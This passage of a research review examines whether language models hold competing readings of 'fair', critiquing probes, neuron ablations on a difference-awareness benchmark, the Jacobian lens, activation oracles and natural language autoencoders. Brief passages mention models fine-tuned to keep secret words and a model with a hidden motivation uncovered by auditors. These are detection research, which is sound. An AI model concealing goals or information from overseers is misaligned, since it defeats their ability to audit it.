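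The leading theory changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time, and only 16% to 18% of answers kept the same one throughout. This is more stable than chance: if the leading theory at each step were chosen at random from the five, it would change 80% of the time and stay the same throughout in fewer than 1% of answers. The leading theory received only 36 points on average, so it can change when the emphasis shifts only slightly.

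Utilitarianism led at the third step in all three models. At that step, the models were prompted to evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may have encouraged the models to weigh benefits and drawbacks.

It is also unclear whether the changes are justified. The scoring model rated how well each answer justified its changes of theory, and the average was about 0.19 out of 1. Nearly all of that average comes from answers with no changes, which automatically received a 1. The scoring model therefore found hardly any of the changes justified, whereas human annotators accepted 94% of those they saw. In an experiment, six OpenAI models were less accurate when they had to use only one theory (53%) than when they reasoned in steps and could mix theories (61%).

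Huang and colleagues trained probes on Llama and Qwen to predict the division of points from the activation at the end of each step. The best layer was 63 of 81 in Llama, with an error (KL divergence) of 0.123, and 17 of 81 in Qwen, with an error of 0.137. A baseline given only the step number had errors of 0.159 for Llama and 0.165 for Qwen. The comparison is needed because a probe could do well just by detecting the third step and predicting utilitarianism.

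But the probe reads the activation after the model has written the step. If the step mentions the greatest benefit for everyone, the activation at its end will contain information about that phrase. Comparing the probe with a word-count classifier trained on the steps would show how much information the activation adds to the text. The probe's five shares also have to add up to 1, so, like Hanna and Mueller's probes for parses, it can't show that two theories are both strongly present.

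Before steering, both models were slightly more accurate on questions where they had kept to one theory than on those where they had switched. Steering widened this gap in Qwen from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points but removed it in Llama. The steered models ran at lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones, which may account for some of these changes.

### Stated framings and unstated readings

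Shi's prompts specify whether to consider a rule or an outcome. A probe that separates the two kinds of prompt shows that the last token carries information about the instructions, which any model that follows instructions must have in some form. Shi similarly describes the result as a distinction between two ways of being asked, not as the adoption of a moral theory. Xu and colleagues avoided naming the ethical frameworks in their prompts, but each framework had its own question template, so the wording still identified the framework.

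The open prompt about fairness, unlike the forced prompts, mentions neither identical nor tailored treatment. A probe trained on the forced prompts can still score it, but there is no correct label to compare the score with, so the researcher has to compare it with the model's answer. Across many cases, a higher score for the tailored-treatment reading before the answer begins should go with more approval of extra visits and less approval of equal visits. A probe that had only learned to detect approval would predict more approval of both.

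Shi ran one test of this kind, using neutral prompts that suggested neither framing. The framing direction's scores had no detectable correlation with the style of reasoning the model then used (*r* = −0.056, *p* = 0.79). However, these figures imply a sample of only about 25 prompts, so the test could easily have missed a true correlation as large as 0.3. A test on "fair" would need about 85 different cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size.

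## Two readings of fairness inside the model

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published test of competing readings of fairness. Earlier studies found that language models often recommend treating groups identically even when a relevant difference seems to call for different treatment. The usual explanation was that models lack *difference awareness*, the ability to recognise when a difference between groups matters. Zhang and colleagues propose that models have this ability but often default to identical treatment because it is easier to apply. They call this *fairness heuristic substitution*, after the psychological finding that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one instead.

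When a model recommends identical treatment, there are three possibilities. It may lack the relevant-differences reading, it may have that reading but not use it on this question, or it may compute both readings and base its answer on identical treatment. Both readings are active only in the third case. Substitution, taken strictly, is the second case, so evidence that both readings were active would count against it.

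### The benchmark and its disputed answers

The questions come from the Difference-Awareness Benchmark, the work of Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found that 32 were based on treating groups the same. Theirs has eight sets of 2,000 questions. In half of each set the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it doesn't. Four sets are about facts, such as which religious groups could claim asylum. Zhang and colleagues used the four that depend on values:

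- N1 asks which of two assumptions about people is more harmful.
- N2 asks which of two phrases is more harmful.
- N3 asks whether a group needs extra help to enter an occupation.
- N4 is about cultural appropriation, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

The main example is a pair of questions from the N3 benchmark. One asks whether there should be an effort to raise the representation of Black Americans, White Americans or neither group among sewing machine operators. The other asks the same about postsecondary teachers. According to the benchmark, Black Americans are underrepresented among the teachers, while neither group is especially underrepresented among the operators.

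| Occupation | Identical treatment | Attention to relevant differences | Benchmark's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewing machine operators | neither | neither | neither |
| Postsecondary teachers | neither | Black Americans | Black Americans |

Only the question about teachers separates the two readings. A model that had never learned the identical-treatment reading could still get both questions right, because attending to relevant differences gives no reason for extra effort when there are none. The "equal" half of the benchmark therefore tests whether a model notices that a difference is absent, and provides little evidence about whether it has a separate identical-treatment reading.

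The answer about teachers is open to dispute. Wang and colleagues say that N3 is based on the assumption that affirmative action is necessary to correct for historical discrimination in employment, and that people can contest a benchmark's values. Rozado (2026), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, describes equal treatment and group-based fairness as two broad approaches to AI decisions. Someone who takes the first approach would answer "neither" for teachers too, which the benchmark would count as a failure of awareness. When studying competing readings, it's better to treat the official answer as correct under one reading. A model that chooses "neither" has then given the answer that fits the other reading, which may or may not be a mistake.

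The pair is also confounded by pay. Wang and colleagues chose occupations that pay more than 1.25 times the median wage for the half of N3 where groups should be treated differently, and less than 0.85 times the median for the other half. A model could get every question right by recommending help for the minority group whenever the job is well paid, even if it had no information about representation.

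Zhang and colleagues left out the factual sets because a wrong answer might come from missing knowledge rather than a lack of difference awareness. But the question about teachers gives no employment figures, so a model that doesn't know them could get it wrong even if it has difference awareness.

### Asking in two stages

Zhang and colleagues tried to bring out the relevant-differences reading by splitting each question into two steps. They first gave the model two principles from the philosopher John Rawls. The liberty principle gives everyone an equal right to the same basic liberties, and the difference principle allows inequalities only if they most benefit the least advantaged. The model then had to decide whether group membership was relevant and reply with one word, "liberty" or "difference". In the second step, they instructed it to use its own judgment and answer the original question.

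They compared this with four alternatives: asking directly, asking the model to reconsider its answer, giving both principles but asking for the answer in one step, and showing two worked examples from the same set. The main measure was Wang and colleagues' DiffAware score:

DiffAware = answers that pick the correct group ÷ questions where the groups should be treated differently

The two-stage method had the highest score in 28 of the 40 comparisons (ten models on each of four sets). These included all ten comparisons on N3, where the average rose from 56.8% with direct questions to 85.0%.

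This is good evidence that the models can give the verdicts of the relevant-differences reading more often than they do by default. It is much weaker evidence that they recognise when a difference is relevant, because a model that always favoured the disadvantaged group would have a perfect DiffAware score. On N3, for example, Qwen2.5-14B's DiffAware score rose from 51% to 87%, but its accuracy on the "equal" questions fell from 78% to 13%, and its overall accuracy fell from 65% to 50%. Eight of the ten models ended with overall accuracy between 49.7% and 54.7% on N3, about what a model would get by recommending help for the minority group every time. The exceptions were GLM-5.1 (71.0%) and Kimi-K2.6 (66.4%).

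The one-word replies explain much of this. The same eight models answered "difference" for more than 96% of the questions in N3, so the first step gave them almost no information about which kind of question they had. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the models now take the shortcut in the first step instead of in the decision.

Another explanation is that the labels fit the question poorly. A right to basic liberties differs from identical treatment in recruitment, and Rawls's difference principle concerns the least advantaged, who could easily include poorly paid sewing machine operators. Someone who took the prompt seriously might well answer "difference" for both occupations.

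Models also lean towards "difference" without any mention of Rawls. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked Llama-3-8B whether the benchmark's questions required it to recognise real differences between groups. It answered yes 88.6% of the time, though yes was correct for only 50.2% of the questions. The reading a model seems to favour can therefore depend on the task. Hosseini and Khanna likewise found that some models chose equal divisions from a list of options but rarely proposed them.

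The count of 28 wins is also fragile. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models benchmark questions in 22 formats that differed only in how the answer options looked and whether the answer came before or after the explanation. In the median case, the format explained 90% of the variation in a model's DiffAware score on one set of questions, and the rest came from differences between repeated runs. Zhang and colleagues asked for a letter and allowed one token of output. In a different format, the large gains on N3 might well remain, but some of the close contests would probably have a different winner. Wang and colleagues advise against averaging across the sets because each rests on its own values, and counting wins across all four has the same weakness.

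### Replacing the label

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the model's one-word reply with a label of their own and left the second step unchanged. For questions where the groups should be treated differently, "difference" is the correct label and "liberty" the wrong one. Averaging the published DiffAware scores over the ten models gives:

| Question set | Direct question | Two steps, "liberty" inserted | Two steps, "difference" inserted |
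|---|---|---|---|
| N1 (harmful assumptions) | 33.0% | 49.8% | 52.8% |
| N2 (harmful phrases) | 24.1% | 49.2% | 53.3% |
| N3 (affirmative action) | 56.8% | 51.7% | 85.5% |
| N4 (cultural appropriation) | 42.9% | 37.2% | 57.4% |

The label clearly affects the decision on N3 and N4 but hardly matters on N1 and N2, where Qwen3-8B did better with the wrong label on both. Zhang and colleagues report this as a puzzle about how the two steps interact, but the result also undermines their explanation of the improvement. Even with the wrong label, the two-step prompt scored far above the direct question on N1 and N2, so telling the model which principle applies can't be the main cause.

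The definitions of the principles cannot explain the effect either, at least on N2, where giving them in a single step produced an average of 22.6%, slightly below the result for the direct question. The cause may be the second prompt, which told the model to exercise its own judgment, since none of the alternatives did so. Pairing that instruction with an irrelevant first step would test this.

The effect on N1 and N2 is probably weak because the model has to choose which assumption or phrase is more harmful in these sets. That requires deciding what makes something harmful, and neither equal liberties nor benefits for the least advantaged is much help with that. N3 and N4 are the relevant sets for readings of fairness.

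### Finding neurons by changing the label

The inserted labels also gave Zhang and colleagues a way to look inside the models. They kept the question the same, inserted "difference" in one run and "liberty" in the other, and recorded every feed-forward neuron at the last token of the input, just before the model answers. For each neuron, they computed:

change = activation with the correct label − activation with the wrong label

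The correct label for the question about teachers is "difference", so the neurons with the largest positive changes form its *difference set* and those with the largest negative changes form its *equal set*. The assignment is reversed for the question about sewing machine operators. Each question therefore has its own two sets, usually with 100 neurons from each layer. Zhang and colleagues did this for seven open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

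The method has a real advantage over most of the probes for moral standards. Both runs contain the same occupation, groups and answer options, so the neurons can't simply be tracking teachers or high pay. What remains is everything that depends on the label, which includes at least three things besides a reading of fairness:

1. The word itself. The model has just "said" either "liberty" or "difference", and attention can carry information about that word to the last token. A neuron that responds to talk of freedom would enter the equal set.
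2. The answer. In the published examples, the equal-treatment option is always (c). If "liberty" makes the model more likely to answer (c), neurons that promote the letter "c" will enter the equal set too.
3. The instruction. Some neurons may respond to having chosen a principle that calls for action as opposed to one that calls for none.

The label also did not reliably force a reading. In Qwen3-4B, changing it from "difference" to "liberty" reduced the DiffAware score on N3 from 80.0% to 16.6%, so the two runs usually led to different verdicts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same change reduced the score only from 85.3% to 72.4%. That model usually recommended help for the disadvantaged group under either label, so it is hard to argue that an identical-treatment reading controlled its answers in the "liberty" run.

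A researcher could control for the wording by repeating the procedure with "identical" and "tailored", with the arbitrary labels "K" and "M", and with the two original words swapped so that "liberty" stands for attention to differences. Neurons that respond to the principle should stay in the same set each time, while neurons that respond to the word "liberty" should switch sets when the words are swapped. Moving the equal-treatment option between (a), (b) and (c) would control for the option letters.

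### What the ablations remove

To test whether the neurons matter, Zhang and colleagues ablated them on N3. They removed the difference set on questions where the groups should be treated differently, and the equal set on questions where they should not be. Relative to the original scores, accuracy fell by an average of 17.11% in the first case and 34.89% in the second, or 14.2 and 20.4 percentage points. Ablating the same number of random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 and 0.4 points.

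The effect is large enough to show that the selected neurons help determine the answer. The comparison with random neurons is a weak test, though, because most random neurons don't respond to the label. Zhang and colleagues chose each question's neurons because they responded to the label on that question, then removed them while the correct label was still in the prompt. If the label affects the answer, removing the neurons it affects most should weaken its influence, whether those neurons represent a principle, a word or the letter "c".

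In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the difference set did more damage than inserting the wrong label, so those neurons must do more than carry the difference between the two labels. They could also carry part of the relevant-differences reading, or do general work needed for any answer to the question.

Zhang and colleagues removed each set only on questions where its own principle gave the correct answer. A crossed ablation, which runs the same removal on the other half of the questions, would help show whether the equal set carries the rival reading or helps the model answer in general. If it carries the rival reading, removing it on the question about teachers should make "Black Americans" *more* likely. If it helps in general, removing it should make the answer worse there too.

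As they stand, the results support the claim that particular neurons carry the label's influence to the answer. This is some evidence for the weakest of the four claims, that a model can represent each reading, because a model that couldn't treat "difference" and "liberty" differently would have no such neurons. The results aren't evidence about questions without a label.

### A more compact equal set

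Zhang and colleagues expected a shortcut to have a simpler representation than the judgment it replaces. They combined the neurons selected for each principle across 2,000 questions, and recorded in a table of ones and zeros which neurons each question had selected. They then compared three properties:

| Measure (average of seven models) | Difference | Equal |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct neurons | 45,686 | 40,463 |
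| Stable rank | 15.48 | 13.43 |
| Pairs selected together | 4.76% | 5.28% |

*Stable rank* estimates how many independent patterns a table contains:

stable rank = sum of the squared singular values ÷ the largest squared singular value

Singular values measure the strength of each pattern in the table. If the neurons selected for every question followed a single pattern, the stable rank would be 1. The last row gives the share of neuron pairs that were selected for the same questions significantly more often than chance predicts. Zhang and colleagues call this the "co-activation rate", but it describes neurons within one set and does not measure whether the two readings are active together.

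All three measures agree in all seven models, so the equal set seems to be more uniform. The difference is modest, and a set of 40,000 neurons is compact only relative to the difference set. The answer format would also produce this difference, because the equal-treatment answer is always (c), whereas the disadvantaged group is sometimes (a) and sometimes (b). Neurons that promote "c" could appear in the equal set for many questions, while the difference set would have to alternate between neurons for "a" and neurons for "b".

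The labels could have the same effect, because "liberty" has a narrower range of uses than "difference" and may change the activations more consistently. Until someone repeats the analysis with shuffled options and other words, the result supports a claim only about the label "liberty" in this format. Even if the equal-treatment reading has a simpler representation, that doesn't show that models use it as a shortcut, because a model can also have a simple representation of a principle it applies after considering the alternatives.

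### The default lean

The result that bears most directly on competing readings comes from questions without labels. Zhang and colleagues asked each question directly, recorded the neurons they had already selected for it, and computed:

lean = total activation of the equal set − total activation of the difference set

A positive number counts as a lean towards equal treatment. In six of the seven models, more than 70% of the questions had a positive lean. Llama-3.1-8B had the most, with 1,963 out of 2,000. Gemma-2-9B was the exception, with 707, although its average lean was still slightly positive (0.007).

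These counts are less informative than they seem. If they come from N3, like the ablations, the 2,000 questions are rewordings of only 382 distinct scenarios. Equal treatment is also the benchmark's answer to half of the questions, so a model with perfect difference awareness might lean towards it 1,000 times. Even so, at least 963 of Llama-3.1-8B's positive leans must come from the other half.

The lean subtracts one set's activity from the other's, so it can be the same whether both sets are strongly active or nearly inactive. Llama-3.1-8B's 1,963 positive leans could therefore come from a model that represents both readings on every question, one slightly more strongly than the other.

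There is a further problem, because neither run used to select the neurons was neutral. Suppose a model ignores the word "liberty" but reacts to "difference". These invented activations describe two of its neurons:

| Neuron | No label | "Liberty" | "Difference" | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | equal set |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | difference set |

Without a label, the lean is 5 − 1 = 4 towards equal treatment, even though "liberty" changed nothing and the two neurons may have nothing to do with equality. The score shows that the model's default state is more like its state after "liberty" than its state after "difference". This could be because the model applies the identical-treatment reading by default, or because nothing has yet prompted it to apply any reading.

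The models' answers are another reason for caution. When Llama-3.1-8B answered the N3 questions directly, it chose the disadvantaged group on 61.3% of the questions where that was the benchmark's correct answer, and was right on about 40% of the "equal" questions. It therefore recommended "neither" at most 39% of the time. If the lean was measured on the same set, the model's neurons leaned towards equal treatment on 98% of questions, but it gave the equal-treatment answer on fewer than half. Either the lean has little influence on the answer or zero is the wrong dividing line between the two readings. Checking whether questions with a larger lean towards equal treatment get "neither" more often would be useful, because the result doesn't depend on where the line is.

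### A comparison with "black" and "white"

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) shows how a reading of an ordinary ambiguous word can be missing on one kind of prompt even though the model has it. The study used the words "black" and "white", which can refer to race or colour. It compared the base version of Llama 3 8B with the *aligned* version, which was trained further to be helpful and safe. The prompts asked the model to match these words with others such as "wallet" and "revolver", without saying whether the subject was race.

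Sun and colleagues copied the activations at "black" and "white" into another prompt, which asked whether a masked word referred to race or color. They measured how much this changed the probability of each answer, then subtracted the change for race from the change for color. A positive score means the copied activations shifted the model toward answering color.

| Source of the activations | Aligned model | Base model |
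|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous "black" and "white" | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| Clearly about colour | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Names associated with race | −0.345 | −0.038 |

The aligned model treated the ambiguous words almost exactly like colours. The results for names show that the model could represent race and that the test could detect it, so the low score for race on ambiguous prompts is informative. Substitution predicts the same pattern for fairness, with the model having a reading but not using it. Replacing the ambiguous activations with ones from a prompt about race also reduced the share of stereotyped answers from 97.3% to 71.2%, which connects the missing reading to the model's behaviour.

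Sun and colleagues interpret the base model's score of about zero as awareness of both meanings. But the model also scored close to zero for names and for clear colours, where only one meaning fits. Since its scores barely changed with meaning, a score near zero can't show that both meanings were present. Reporting the changes for race and colour separately would have been more informative than reporting the difference between them.

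### Measuring each reading separately

Zhang and colleagues' experiment needs the same correction. To compute the lean, they had to calculate each set's total activation on every question, but they lack a baseline for how high each total must be to count as an active reading.

The baseline questions should mention the same groups and occupation but have nothing to do with fairness. One could read, "A survey of postsecondary teachers lists the following groups. Which name has the fewest letters?" For each set of neurons, the researcher would then compute:

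score = (total on the fairness question − average total on baseline questions) ÷ spread of the baseline totals

The neurons should come from one half of the occupations and the scores from the other, so that rewordings of one scenario don't end up in both halves. This requires one equal set and one difference set for all questions, made up of the neurons that remain selected when the label words and option order change.

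The questions that matter are those like the one about teachers, where the readings disagree, preferably with the employment figures included so that missing knowledge can't decide the answer. On each question, without any label, the researcher would check whether both scores exceed a threshold set on the baseline questions, the criterion for co-active readings. The possible results correspond to different explanations of why a model answers "neither":

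| Equal score | Difference score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| high | low | the model replaced one reading with the other |
| high | high | both readings were active and equal treatment won |
| low | high | the difference reading was active but did not decide the answer |
| low | low | something else decided it, such as a habit of choosing (c) |

A low difference score supports replacement only if the same neurons score high when the prompt spells out the relevant-differences reading. If they don't, the model may lack that reading, or the detector may not work.

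When both scores are high, ablating each set separately on the unlabelled question would show whether the two readings also push the answer in different directions.

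## Reading unspoken interpretations in words

A probe or a set of neurons can detect only the readings a researcher chose beforehand, and someone has to label the features of a sparse autoencoder. Three newer methods turn an activation into text. The Jacobian lens gives a ranked list of words, an activation oracle answers questions about the activation, and a natural language autoencoder writes a description of it. On the open prompt about school visits, any of them might reveal a reading of "fair" that the model's answer doesn't mention, including one the researcher hadn't thought of.

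### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens ignores whatever the remaining layers would do to a vector from the middle of the model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this by measuring what those layers do on average. If one number in a middle vector changes slightly, the numbers in the final vectors change too, at the same token and at later ones. A *Jacobian* is the table of these rates of change. The averaged version for layer *l* is:

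*J* = average of [change in final vector at token *t′* ÷ change in layer-*l* vector at token *t*]

The average covers every token *t*, every token *t′* from *t* onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. To read an activation, the researcher replaces all the remaining layers with this one table:

word probabilities = softmax(output matrix × norm(*J* × vector at layer *l*))

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model normally applies before the output matrix. Without *J*, the formula is essentially the logit lens.

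Averaging over prompts separates the concept an activation represents from its effect in any one prompt. In a question about how many legs a spider has, activity for "spider" pushes the model towards "8". In other contexts the same activity pushes it towards other words, but in all of them it also makes "spider" itself more likely at some point. The exact number of prompts matters little, since a lens averaged over only ten already beat the logit lens and the tuned lens in the paper's tests.

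In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply". The model only counted to five, but as it did, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output, as well as "thoughts" and "consciousness".

Words on the list can also affect the answer. The lens listed "spider" in the middle layers for the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this produced the predicted answer for 70% of 50 two-step questions. The best reason to try the lens on "fair" is that a reading of the word would be a similar unspoken step between the question and the verdict.

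### What the lens can miss

The basic lens has one direction per token, so "prompt injection" shows up only as "prompt" and "injection". "Identical treatment" would split the same way. The lens's list of words also doesn't show how the words relate. If it contains "same", "pupils" and "visits", the model may be applying a standard of sameness, or it may only have registered that two schools get the same number of visits.

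Gurnee and colleagues tried to work around the first problem with a *template lens*. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that the word would naturally complete, then averaged the activations at the ends of those passages. This lens could list "blackmail" where the basic one listed only "black". A researcher could build a template for "equal treatment" in the same way. However, the template lens sometimes shows the model's eventual answer instead of the steps before it.

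The lists are also useful only at certain depths. In roughly the first third of the layers they are mostly noise, and in the last few they mostly predict the next token. In Sonnet 4.5, the useful range runs from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Even there, the researchers can't make sense of some lists.

A more serious problem for "fair" is that a model can use information that the lens does not list. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right column, but numbers appeared in the lens only when the prompt asked how long a line was. The lens also listed information that the model did not use in every task. With a passage in Spanish, the lens listed "Spanish" during every task, but swapping it for "French" changed only some of the results. After the swap, the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous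 author who wrote in it, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the unaffected tasks to speaking grammatically without thinking about grammar. A quick verdict on a familiar fairness question might be similarly automatic. If so, the reading behind it might never appear in the list, so a list with no words for identical treatment is weak evidence that the model lacks that reading.

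### Ambiguous inputs and competing concepts

Gurnee and colleagues did not test "fair" or any other value term for rival readings, and they did not test an ordinary ambiguous word such as "bank" either. They did, however, create artificial ambiguity by blending two country names at the model's input:

input vector = (1 − α) × vector for country B + α × vector for country A

They put the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer they measured where the activation lay on the line from pure B (0) to pure A (1). In the early layers, this position moved smoothly as α increased. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one end and then jumped to the other. Even when the blend favoured neither country on average, most individual sentences ended up near 0 or near 1 in the middle layers.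 The part of the activation along the two countries' lens directions showed this jump in earlier layers, and more sharply, than the rest.

A position on a line has the same weakness as an A-minus-B score, because 0.5 could mean that both countries are active or that neither is. This doesn't undermine the finding of commitment, which rests on values near 0 and 1, but the values near 0.5 can't show that both countries were active in the early layers. The paper also reports the lens rank of whichever country ranked higher, which gives no information about the other one.

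The result suggests that a model can settle on one interpretation of a token fairly early. It may not carry over to "fair". One reason is that no real text produces a blended vector. Another is that the model has to identify one country to make sense of the sentence, whereas it can process a question about fairness without choosing a conception. If readings of "fair" coexisted only in the first third of the model, the lens would probably miss them, and probes or sparse autoencoders would be a better choice.

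A second experiment comes closer to the joint count that a test for co-active readings needs. The model copied out an unrelated sentence while following an instruction to concentrate on two things, and the researchers checked which of them appeared in the top ten words at each copied token:

| Held in mind | Second item present when the first is | Same measure across separate prompts |
|---|---|---|
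| citrus fruits and farm animals | 46% | 53% |
| a topic and an arithmetic problem | 9% | 29% |

The last column is a control, in which each instruction appeared alone in its own prompt. Two topics appeared at the same token about as often as they would if neither affected the other, while a topic and a computed arithmetic answer tended to appear at different tokens. So two concepts can be active at the same token, at least when the prompt names both. If each reading of "fair" involves working out a verdict, the readings may also tend to appear at different tokens, and a researcher who checks only one token could miss one of them.

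Related words create the opposite risk. "Equal" and "need" might both appear after "fair" just because they belong to the same family of words. After the single word "shark", the lens listed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read a list of 80 words from one category, nearly all of them appeared in the lens after it had read only the first few. With unrelated words, only about six of those already read appeared across the useful layers, and one or two at any single layer.

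A word clearly tied to one reading may appear even when the model doesn't favour that reading. In another test, a sentence implied France without naming it, and the prompt asked for a country that the sentence did *not* describe. Removing the direction for "France" from the earlier part of the useful range made the model about five times as likely to answer "France" by mistake, so the unspoken concept had apparently been helping the model avoid that answer. Words for identical treatment could similarly appear because the model is rejecting that reading.

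The paper comes closest to a conflict of values with choices such as improving animal welfare or keeping food costs low. The researchers found which option Sonnet 4.5 preferred, then started its reply with the other one. The word "BUT" became prominent in the lens, although in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been given. This looks like a signal of conflict, which fits the fourth claim about holding two readings, that the model registers the ambiguity. However, "BUT" doesn't identify the objection, so it can't show that a second reading is active.

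### Activation oracles

A list of words leaves the researcher to work out how they fit together. An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations in sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle by further training a copy of the model it was meant to examine, which they call the target. The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer the activations came from, a row of question marks as placeholders, and an ordinary question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the software adds one of the target's activations at each placeholder:

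new vector = oracle's vector + (length of oracle's vector) × (activation ÷ length of activation)

The scaling makes the added part as long as the vector already there, so activations from different layers arrive at a consistent size.

The oracles learned from about a million examples of three tasks. In the first, they answered questions about hidden instructions the target had received, such as what tone to adopt. In the second, they answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the third, they predicted up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. Every example had a known answer, which is hard to get for an unspoken reading of "fair".

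An oracle might succeed by recovering the input text from the activations and then answering from the text. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned target models on facts about 100 invented people. They then gave the models only a name, as in "My name is Maria Silva", and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. The oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The answers were not in the prompt, so oracles can recover some information that exists only in the target's weights. However, the researchers warn that oracles often give an answer even when their confidence is low.

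### Blind spots and false confidence

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model it will be used to study can make it worse at reading that model. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained oracles on some of these copies. The effect was clearest for copies trained only to give hints about their word. An oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same secret.

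The drop from 94% to 71% shows that training on any secret-keeping copy reduced performance somewhat, while the further drop to 35% is specific to the word. A probe could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to name it, so the oracle had received the information but learned not to report it, possibly because a concept present in every training example doesn't help the oracle tell one example from another. The differences between oracles were smaller for copies trained to refuse requests for the secret.

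A reading of "fair" is relevant to only a small part of ordinary text, so a standard oracle is less likely to have this blind spot. The risk is greater if the researcher fine-tunes a model to apply one reading everywhere and then trains an oracle on that model. In either case, the researcher can use the forced prompts to check whether the oracle can report each reading.

An oracle's stated confidence doesn't help in spotting such failures. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on 20 secret words, with 6,000 samples for each combination of oracle and confidence measure. The oracles' ratings of their own confidence, from 0 to 100, were not a useful signal of whether their answers were right. For the secret word "blue", an oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. Asking the same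 question 20 times and measuring how often the most common answer came back gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

The best method was to fix the 20 candidate words in advance and compare how probable the oracle found each:

confidence in candidate *c* = *P*(*c*) ÷ sum of *P* over all candidates

This also made every oracle more accurate, in some cases more than twice as accurate as with free text. Torrielli and colleagues suggest that generic words such as "secret" otherwise take probability away from the right answer. Accuracy also depended on the layer. One oracle was right 6% of the time with activations from halfway through the target and 41% of the time with activations from three-quarters of the way through.

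A fixed list also suits "fair", but because the shares add up to 1, they can't show that two readings are both strong. The researcher should instead compare each reading's probability with its own baseline.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle is trained to answer questions correctly, whereas a *natural language autoencoder* is trained without questions. Its descriptions are scored by how well another model can rebuild the original activation from them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a setup with three copies of one model. The target model stays unchanged. The *verbaliser* writes a description of an activation, and the *reconstructor* tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone. Neuronpedia (2026) identifies the pairing of verbaliser and reconstructor, with its mostly unsupervised training, as the key difference from earlier methods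 such as activation oracles.

Training uses reinforcement learning to improve both parts together. According to AI Beat (2026), the reward is the negative squared error, and a further penalty keeps the descriptions from turning into an unreadable code:

reward = −‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²

Here **h** is the original activation and **ĥ** the reconstruction. A common way to report the result is the fraction of variance explained:

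variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. AI Beat reports scores of 0.6 to 0.8 for Claude Haiku and Opus models. The abstract of *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that the descriptions also became more informative during training, although training optimised only reconstruction.

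The descriptions can carry information about a model. In a test with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a hidden motivation, auditors who had the autoencoder but not the relevant training data identified the motivation 12% to 15% of the time. Without the autoencoder, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

But a description with a good reconstruction score can still contain false statements. In one of Anthropic's examples, the description referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Anthropic points out that errors about the text are easy to catch, while similar errors about the model's reasoning are much harder to check. Its researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and try to confirm them with other methods.

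The score is also insensitive to small distinctions. Suppose the second reading of "fair" accounts for 2% of the variance in the activations. A description that omits it loses at most about 0.02 in variance explained, which is small next to the 0.2 to 0.4 that the reconstruction already misses. Training therefore rewards the verbaliser very little for mentioning that reading. Descriptions may also contain false statements. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the verbaliser and reconstructor learn together, so the reconstructor may adapt to false statements that consistently help it rebuild the activation.

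### Whose knowledge is in the description?

Suppose a verbaliser describes the activation at the question mark as "weighing equal treatment against the disadvantages of rural pupils". The verbaliser could write this sentence, which seems to name both readings, just as fluently if the target had computed only one reading or neither. It only has to recover from the activation that the text is about fairness and visits to rural schools. It can supply the rest because it is itself a language model and was trained on many arguments about equality and disadvantage.

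The way these models are trained makes this more likely. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, explains that both parts are first trained on examples written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was shown text and asked to "imagine the internal processing of a hypothetical language model" reading it. The verbaliser therefore starts by imitating guesses made from text, and its explanatory style persists through later training. The same problem arises when an oracle recovers the topic and then answers from general knowledge. The Jacobian lens can't compose such an argument, though a researcher may still read one into the list it produces.

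A text-only control measures how often such guessing names both readings. The researcher gives an ordinary copy of the describing model the prompt, without any activations, and asks what a model reading that prompt might be considering. If this copy names both readings as often as the oracle or verbaliser does, their descriptions provide no evidence beyond the text.

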